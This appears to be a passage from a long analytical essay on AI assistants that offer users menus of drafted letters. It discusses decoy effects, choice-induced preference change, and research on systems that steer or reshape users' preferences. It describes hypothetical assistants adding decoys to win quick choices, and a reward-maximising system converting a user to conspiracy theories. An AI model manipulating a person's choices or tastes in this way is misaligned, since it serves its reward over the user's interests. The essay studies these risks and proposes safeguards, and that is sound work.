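He also argues that even a well-motivated AI would need to understand a lot about human values to ask good questions. "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is normally a pointless question, but it matters if a cat is between the machine and the wall. The AI must also interpret the answers and recognise when a preference is ambiguous. An AI told to ask how to pose a question whenever it can get any answer it wants might end up treating every trivial question as delicate, because a sufficiently capable AI might always have that ability.

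A reply in the comments defends the proposal by comparing the AI to a person, Alice, who wants to help Bob and can ask sensible questions without knowing what his values would become after long reflection. She could even help an alien, making some mistakes but probably no catastrophic ones. Armstrong answers that she would first need a theory of the alien's mind, or she would project human assumptions onto what it said. The response is that Alice could act conservatively until she had learned such a theory, and that it would be surprising if a very intelligent Alice couldn't learn it.

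For an assistant that drafts letters, the comparison with Alice is convincing up to a point. A friend can usefully show the woman two drafts without a complete account of her values, and a bad draft does limited harm. But context effects make "informatively" hard to define. A menu of A and C and a menu of A, C and D both describe their letters accurately, yet she may choose differently from each. There is a good argument for the shorter menu here, since D tells her nothing about whether she prefers warmth or compromise. Whether C belongs between A and B is a harder question. Asking her how she wants to see the options would help only if she understood how each format would affect her.

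Armstrong's point about motivation also applies to much simpler systems. If a developer rewards an assistant when users choose quickly and confidently, the assistant may learn to add decoys because they make choosing easier, even if no one intended this.

### Safeguards

The most direct protection against decoys is to remove any letter that is worse than another on the menu under every plausible utility. An accurate chooser would never pick such a letter, so she loses nothing if the plausible utilities include her own. If they don't, the rule could remove a letter she wants. For example, if the system assigns no value to a sentence asking after her brother's children, it might remove a draft containing that sentence as a clumsier copy of C.

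Shuffling the options prevents the system from always putting its favourite in the best position, but doesn't remove the attraction effect. Hasan and colleagues found the effect in all six orders. The target's share was 66% when the order was decoy, target, competitor, but only 56–57% when the competitor was between the other two. Separating similar drafts might therefore help more than shuffling them. But Brendl and colleagues still found a clear effect with the bottles when the competitor was between the target and its decoy.

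A "none of these" button limits the harm from a bad set of options, because the woman can reject them all and write the letter herself. It offers little protection against steering her toward one acceptable letter over another, since she has no reason to reject a letter that is good enough.

The system could also reserve one place for a draft picked at random from the candidate pool. This guards against a menu on which the learned reward overrates every draft. It also helps test the selection method, because if people pick the random draft as often as the selected ones, the selection isn't helping them. But a random draft is often worse than the others, so it takes a place a better letter could fill and may act as a decoy. None of the experiments on context effects described here tested a random draft or a "none of these" button, so the case for both rests on reasoning.

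Asking the woman to explain her pick could make decoys sway her more, even if the aim is to make her think harder. Simonson told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for justifications. Decoys had a larger effect on these students than on those whose choices stayed private, perhaps because "it is clearly better than that one" is an easy reason to give. The compromise effect was about the same in both groups.

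A developer can test for steering by showing some menus with one option missing. Huber and colleagues similarly asked 93 of their students to choose again two weeks later without the decoys. In 109 cases, a student switched between target and competitor, but 40 of these switches were from the competitor to the target once the decoy was gone, the opposite of what the decoy should cause. One changed pick is therefore weak evidence that a menu steered someone, and the developer would need to compare many picks.

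A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests using two AIs with opposing goals, one that proposes a plan to a human judge and another that argues against it to a different judge. If the judges reach very different conclusions, there was probably something wrong with how at least one AI presented the matter. For letters, two systems could build separate menus from the same pool, and the woman could choose from the combined list once dominated drafts were removed. This would make it harder for either system to leave out a letter unnoticed, though two systems trained on the same comparisons might leave out the same one.

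## When choosing changes what a person later prefers

The calculations so far assume that picking a letter doesn't change the woman's taste. If sending a plain letter makes her like plain letters more, the letters she is offered today also affect how good later ones will seem to her. The assistant then has to decide which of her tastes to serve.

### Do people come to like what they chose?

The classic evidence is an experiment that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1956. People rated a set of items, chose between two of them, and then rated the items again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected item's to fall, a pattern psychologists call spreading. The usual explanation is that people change their opinions to relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort they feel about the good points of what they rejected and the bad points of what they chose.

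Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, object that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imperfect, and a choice can reveal a preference that the first rating missed. Suppose 100 people each rate a warm letter and a plain letter 7 out of 10, but half actually prefer the warm letter by one point and half prefer the plain letter by one point. Each person picks their favorite and then rates both letters accurately. Everyone now rates the chosen letter one point higher than the other, although no one's taste has changed.

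They make the same point about a study by Egan, Santos and Bloom, in which four-year-olds chose between two of three items they had rated equally, and then between the rejected item and the third. If we call the items apple, banana and cherry, a child who picks the apple over the banana then chooses between the banana and the cherry. Egan and colleagues expected half the children to choose the banana if their preferences hadn't changed. Only 37% did, compared with 53% of children who had received the first item at random.

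But three items have six possible orders of preference, and picking the apple over the banana leaves only three of them:

- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

Three orders of preference are consistent with rejecting the banana, and the banana ranks above the cherry in only one of them. If all six possible orders were equally common at the start and the children made no errors, a third of those who rejected the banana should then choose it over the cherry. If they picked the item they preferred 90% of the time, the figure would be 39%. The observed 37% is therefore no evidence that rejecting the banana made children like it less.

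To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first placed seventh and ninth. Some students chose before the second ranking and others after it. Spreading appeared even among students who had not yet chosen, so the effect of choosing is the difference in spreading between the two groups.

Chen and Risen also offer a general proof that stable preferences produce spreading. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the proof is wrong in general, although its conclusion holds in a particular case. The original experiments are still unreliable, because the students in the later-choice group showed spreading before they chose.

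Studies designed to avoid this problem do find a change. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence of publication bias. If the changes follow a bell-shaped distribution, a random person who has chosen would show more spreading than a random person in the control group about 61% of the time.

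Choosing does not always change preferences. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) tested 586 people with gambles for real money. People were randomly assigned to see eight target gambles paired either with obviously worse gambles, so that they would choose the targets, or with obviously better ones, so that they would reject them. They then compared each target with a new gamble. Those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

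These results are compatible with the meta-analysis because the first choices between gambles involved no trade-off, so they gave people little reason to feel dissonance. Choosing between a warm letter and a plain one does involve a trade-off, and a letter's merits are harder to judge than a gamble's odds, so the meta-analysis is probably the better guide to choices between letters.

But the change may not last until she writes to someone else. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, describes two early experiments that tracked ratings over time. Changes in ratings of books lasted at least 30 minutes, while changes in ratings of jobs had disappeared after 90 minutes. Few studies have followed people for weeks or months.

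### Menus that shape later choices

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a system that repeatedly recommends items to someone whose preferences depend on their past picks. In each of T rounds, the system shows k of n items, and the person picks item i with probability

P(i) = fᵢ(v) / Σ fⱼ(v)

where the sum runs over the items on the menu. The list v, called the memory vector, records the share of past picks that went to each item, and fᵢ(v) is the score that item i has for a person with that history. The system doesn't know these functions at the start. After each pick, it receives a reward for the chosen item, such as advertising revenue, and v changes.

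Regret here is the reward the system could have received from a target mix of picks, minus the reward it did receive. The calculation leaves out the person's own utility, so a system with low regret is meeting its objective but may still leave the person worse off.

Whether low regret is possible depends on what the algorithm is compared with. The system can't force a pick. For example, if every item always has the same score and menus have two items, no item can receive more than half the picks on average. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can always match the best fixed mix of menus, even when given the person's preference functions. Some mixes give high rewards later only if the system commits to them early, and there is no way to tell in advance which one will. They instead compare their algorithm with the mixes of picks that the system could bring about immediately, whatever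 the person had picked before.

Regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds if two conditions hold. First, every item's score must always stay above a minimum, so that the person is never completely unwilling to pick it. Second, the system must be able to predict the scores for any history after observing the person in a small range of histories. The average regret per round then falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. This makes the result more relevant to a video site, where people choose often, than to someone who writes a few letters a year.

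In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2023) assume that a person's memory of past picks fades. Each round multiplies the weight of older picks by γ (here a memory factor, not the precision of choice). With γ = 0.9, roughly the last ten picks dominate. If memory is long, the method no longer needs the second condition, only that scores change smoothly with the person's history.

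They can compete with many more mixes if an item's score stays within a constant factor of

(1 − λ)vᵢ + λ

where vᵢ is the item's share of remembered picks and λ is a small number that keeps unfamiliar items in play. Under this condition, people like things more as they become familiar. If memory is long but still much shorter than the whole interaction, the system can have low regret against almost any mix of picks, including one in which the person nearly always picks the same item.

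One of their algorithms, designed for people with short memories, shows how this happens. To promote an item, it puts that item on every menu alongside the items with the smallest share of the person's memory. Suppose there are five kinds of letter, the system shows two at a time, λ is 0.1, and each score equals the formula above. At first, the woman is equally familiar with all five kinds and picks the promoted one half the time. Each pick makes it more familiar, while its rivals stay unfamiliar. Its share of her picks eventually settles at about 87%. If the system showed two kinds at random instead, each of the five would get about 20% of her picks over the long run, so the strong preference comes from the choice of menus.

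The guarantees are weaker for less orderly preferences. Agarwal and Brown construct smooth preference functions for which, when memory is short, no algorithm has low regret within a very large number of rounds, even if the rewards never change. This difficulty could protect the person, since a system that can't predict how her tastes will respond can't reliably steer them.

### Which preferences should count?

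In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function depends on their state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him one has a reward of −100 under his original preferences and 100 under the preferences he would acquire. A system that maximizes his total reward, scoring each step by his preferences at that moment, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

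To see how this affects a menu, suppose the woman now has to write two letters refusing loans, first to her brother and later to a cousin. For the first, the assistant offers either one warm letter and one plain one, or two plain letters. For the second, it always offers one of each. She picks accurately, and picking a plain letter changes her taste.

| Taste | Warm letter | Plain letter |
|---|---|---|
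| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Acquired after picking a plain letter | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| On reflection, long afterwards | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the first menu has both kinds, she sends two warm letters. If it has only plain ones, she sends a plain letter, comes to like plainness, and sends another. The total utility of the two letters depends on which taste we use:

| Judged by | First menu: warm and plain | First menu: two plain |
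|---|---|---|
| Her taste before the first choice | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Her taste when she picks each letter | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Her taste after both letters | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Her taste on reflection | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The plain-only menu is better only when judged by the taste she ends up with. If she had more letters to write, it would also be better when judged by her taste at the time of each pick. The two menus tie on that measure with four letters, and the plain-only menu leads by 4.1 to 4.0 with five.

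Two of these comparisons also depend on numbers that can't be inferred from her choices. Adding 0.2 to both utilities under her original taste wouldn't change any of her picks, but it would raise the first figure in the "after both letters" row to 2.0 and reverse the result. The "when she picks" row has the same problem. The other two rows don't, because each uses a single taste to evaluate both menus.

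Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including versions of these four, and find a flaw in each. Using the person's initial preferences can prevent legitimate changes of mind and can also leave the person unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one, and an assistant that followed his initial preference would keep encouraging him. Using final preferences gives the AI the most freedom to change them. Using preferences on reflection requires someone to decide which reflection counts.

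Having the system plan less far ahead reduces some kinds of influence but not others. A system that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for the user's later loss of trust.

Their most cautious proposal allows an AI's policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could reach. Suppose that without the assistant the woman would write two warm letters, each slightly worse than the assistant's under every taste. As we would want, the test allows the assistant to offer both kinds of letter and rejects offering only plain ones, because under her original taste two plain letters are worth 1.0 and her own warm letters are worth, say, 1.4.

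But if she would have written two slightly worse plain letters herself, the plain-only menu passes and the menu with both kinds fails, because her acquired taste values the two warm letters she would pick at only 0.8, well below her own plain ones. The test therefore rejects the menu that her present taste favours because of a taste she may never acquire. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be too restrictive, and in some of their examples it permits only inaction.

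In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest judging an assistant by the standards of its role instead of by a person's preferences. A standard for writing assistants might forbid making a user easier to please by leaving out a letter she would probably like. That would rule out the plain-only menu without deciding which taste is right, although people would still have to agree on the standard.

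### Why satisfaction can be misleading

In the two-letter example, a developer who surveyed users after the second letter would find that satisfaction averaged 0.9 with the plain-only menu and 0.8 with the other, and might then adopt the plain-only menu. Yet that menu is worse by both the women's original taste and their taste on reflection. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles the final-preference objective because it trains on judgements people make after seeing the output.

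Choosing can also raise satisfaction when the menu doesn't change which letter people send. Suppose one group receives the compromise, C, and another picks between C and its clumsier copy, D. People in the second group who choose accurately also send C. If choosing C raises their rating of it by half a point, the menu appears half a point better than the single output. The women may really enjoy the letter more, but the menu hasn't improved the letter their brothers receive.

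*I Choose, Therefore I Like*, a study of preferences for faces, describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan that supports this concern. Participants believed they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see, but their choices were arbitrary. Their ratings of the "chosen" options rose when they thought they had made the choice, but not when they thought a computer had. An assistant that sends one letter makes the choice for the person, as the computer did, so comparing satisfaction ratings may favour menus.

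A developer could measure this bias by randomly assigning people to rate the letters either just before or just after choosing one. The difference between the groups would estimate the immediate effect of choosing, and asking again weeks later would show whether that effect lasts. Independent readers who hadn't chosen any of the letters could also judge them. These checks would stop the developer from mistaking a change in taste for a better letter, but they wouldn't show which of the woman's tastes ought to count.

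### Preferences formed by deciding

All these calculations assume that the woman has a definite taste at each moment, but she may instead form one while she reads. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (2020) argues that people often learn what they like by observing and explaining their own behaviour. The paper describes an experiment in which people chose a favourite jam, the experimenters secretly switched the jams, and the people then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

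Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences, but from their reasons and values. On this view, the woman may value both honesty and closeness to her brother without having decided how much of one to give up for the other. Seeing a warm letter and a plain one helps her form that preference by giving her specific options to reason about. An EUS calculated beforehand is therefore at best a forecast of what she will conclude.

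When a menu of outputs changes what a person prefers, the reason for the change matters in judging the menu, and her choice alone doesn't reveal it. Suppose she is choosing between two drafts of a letter to her brother. If she picks the plain one because comparing them made her see that he needs a clear answer, the menu has changed her preference for a good reason. If she invents a reason for whichever draft she happened to pick, her new preference is a weaker guide to later letters.

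The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that some options are on a par, meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) explains the view with Chang's example of apple pie and lemon sorbet. Someone who has tasted both may find neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, improving the pie slightly with whipped cream should make it tastier than the sorbet. But the person may still find neither tastier, so the original desserts can't have been equal.

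No single utility function can represent this. If the pie and the sorbet have the same utility, and adding cream raises the utility of the pie, then the pie with cream must have a higher utility than the sorbet. Some philosophers reply that one dessert is better or the two are equal, and the person just doesn't know which. If they are right, a hidden utility still exists and a menu can help recover it.

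On Chang's view, the person can give herself a reason to choose an option by committing to it, even though facts about the options don't settle the choice. If the woman decides to be the kind of sister who speaks plainly, that commitment becomes a reason to send the plain letter. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that flipping a coin is acceptable when options are uncertain or can't be compared, but that their being on a par never justifies it. A system that sends the warm letter because it scores 0.01 higher does much the same as flipping a coin. A menu leaves the commitment to her, a benefit that EUS doesn't measure.

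### Can a system recognise such a choice?

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify these cases. Wang calls the options incommensurable, meaning that neither is preferred and they are not equal. There are two standard ways to handle several objectives, and Wang argues that neither works:

- A weighted sum gives every option a number, so one option must be better or the two must be equal.
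- Pareto optimisation keeps every option that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. It keeps options that are on a par, but also options that are equal and options between which the choice is easy.

High uncertainty about what to choose doesn't identify these cases either, since a person can also be uncertain because information is missing or the options are equally good. Wang adds that choices are unreliable training data, because the same pick can reflect a preference the person already had, one formed by deliberating, or an arbitrary selection.

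The letters example shows how this problem can arise with learned rewards. Suppose the woman finds warm and plain letters on a par and picks each half the time over hundreds of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to her choices will estimate that they have equal utility, with a posterior that narrows as comparisons accumulate. The assistant then improves the last line of the warm letter, which raises its score by 0.05. Because the posterior is narrow, the system estimates almost no gain from offering both letters and sends the warm one alone. But she may not prefer the improved warm letter to the plain one.

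Choice data can sometimes show that a person's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If she picks the warm and plain letters equally often, and the improved warm letter over the original 90% of the time, the formula predicts that she will also pick the improved letter over the plain one 90% of the time. If she picks it only about half the time, exact equality between the warm and plain letters is a poor explanation of her choices. But this pattern doesn't prove that the letters are on a par, because she may find two similar letters easier to compare than two different ones.

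Wang suggests using an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights, each representing a permissible way to balance the objectives. The agent has a preference only if all the models agree. Suppose three models give warmth a weight of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and give plainness the rest. A purely warm letter scores higher than a purely plain one under the third model and lower under the first. Adding 0.05 to the warm letter's score leaves the models in disagreement, as Chang's argument requires, while adding 0.2 makes them all prefer the warm letter.

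An ensemble that represents ordinary uncertainty about her taste could give the same scores. Wang recognises that the two have different meanings, since being uncertain means assuming that one set of weights is correct. But Wang doesn't explain how to find the permissible weights, and Wang's argument implies that choice data alone isn't enough to find them. The proposal does show that an agent can optimise without reducing everything to one number, so the strong claim applies to particular designs, not to every system that optimises.

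Chang proposes that the machine recognise hard choices and bring in a person. Wang replies that this is often impractical, because a self-driving car can't hand over every difficult trade-off to its driver and many agents are meant to relieve people of choices. This objection is good for cars and automated trading but weak for a letter that the woman has time to read. Wang also accepts that identifying hard choices matters most where decisions are neither very frequent nor very fast.

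The assistant can show her both letters without knowing whether they are on a par, as long as the plausible utilities differ enough to justify the reading time. She should make the choice whether that difference comes from missing information or from a question she hasn't settled. The assistant must not treat a long record of evenly split picks as proof that the letters are interchangeable, and it must keep offering both kinds when that record could reflect a hard choice.

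The distinction matters more when the assistant decides what to do before and after offering the menu. If the assistant is uncertain about her taste, a few more questions could resolve that, but if the letters are on a par, further questions about her existing taste won't help. A pick that reveals a general taste for plainness is also a reason to send the cousin a plain letter, while a decision to be plain with her brother may concern only him. The assistant could ask her which it was, though she might not have decided that either.
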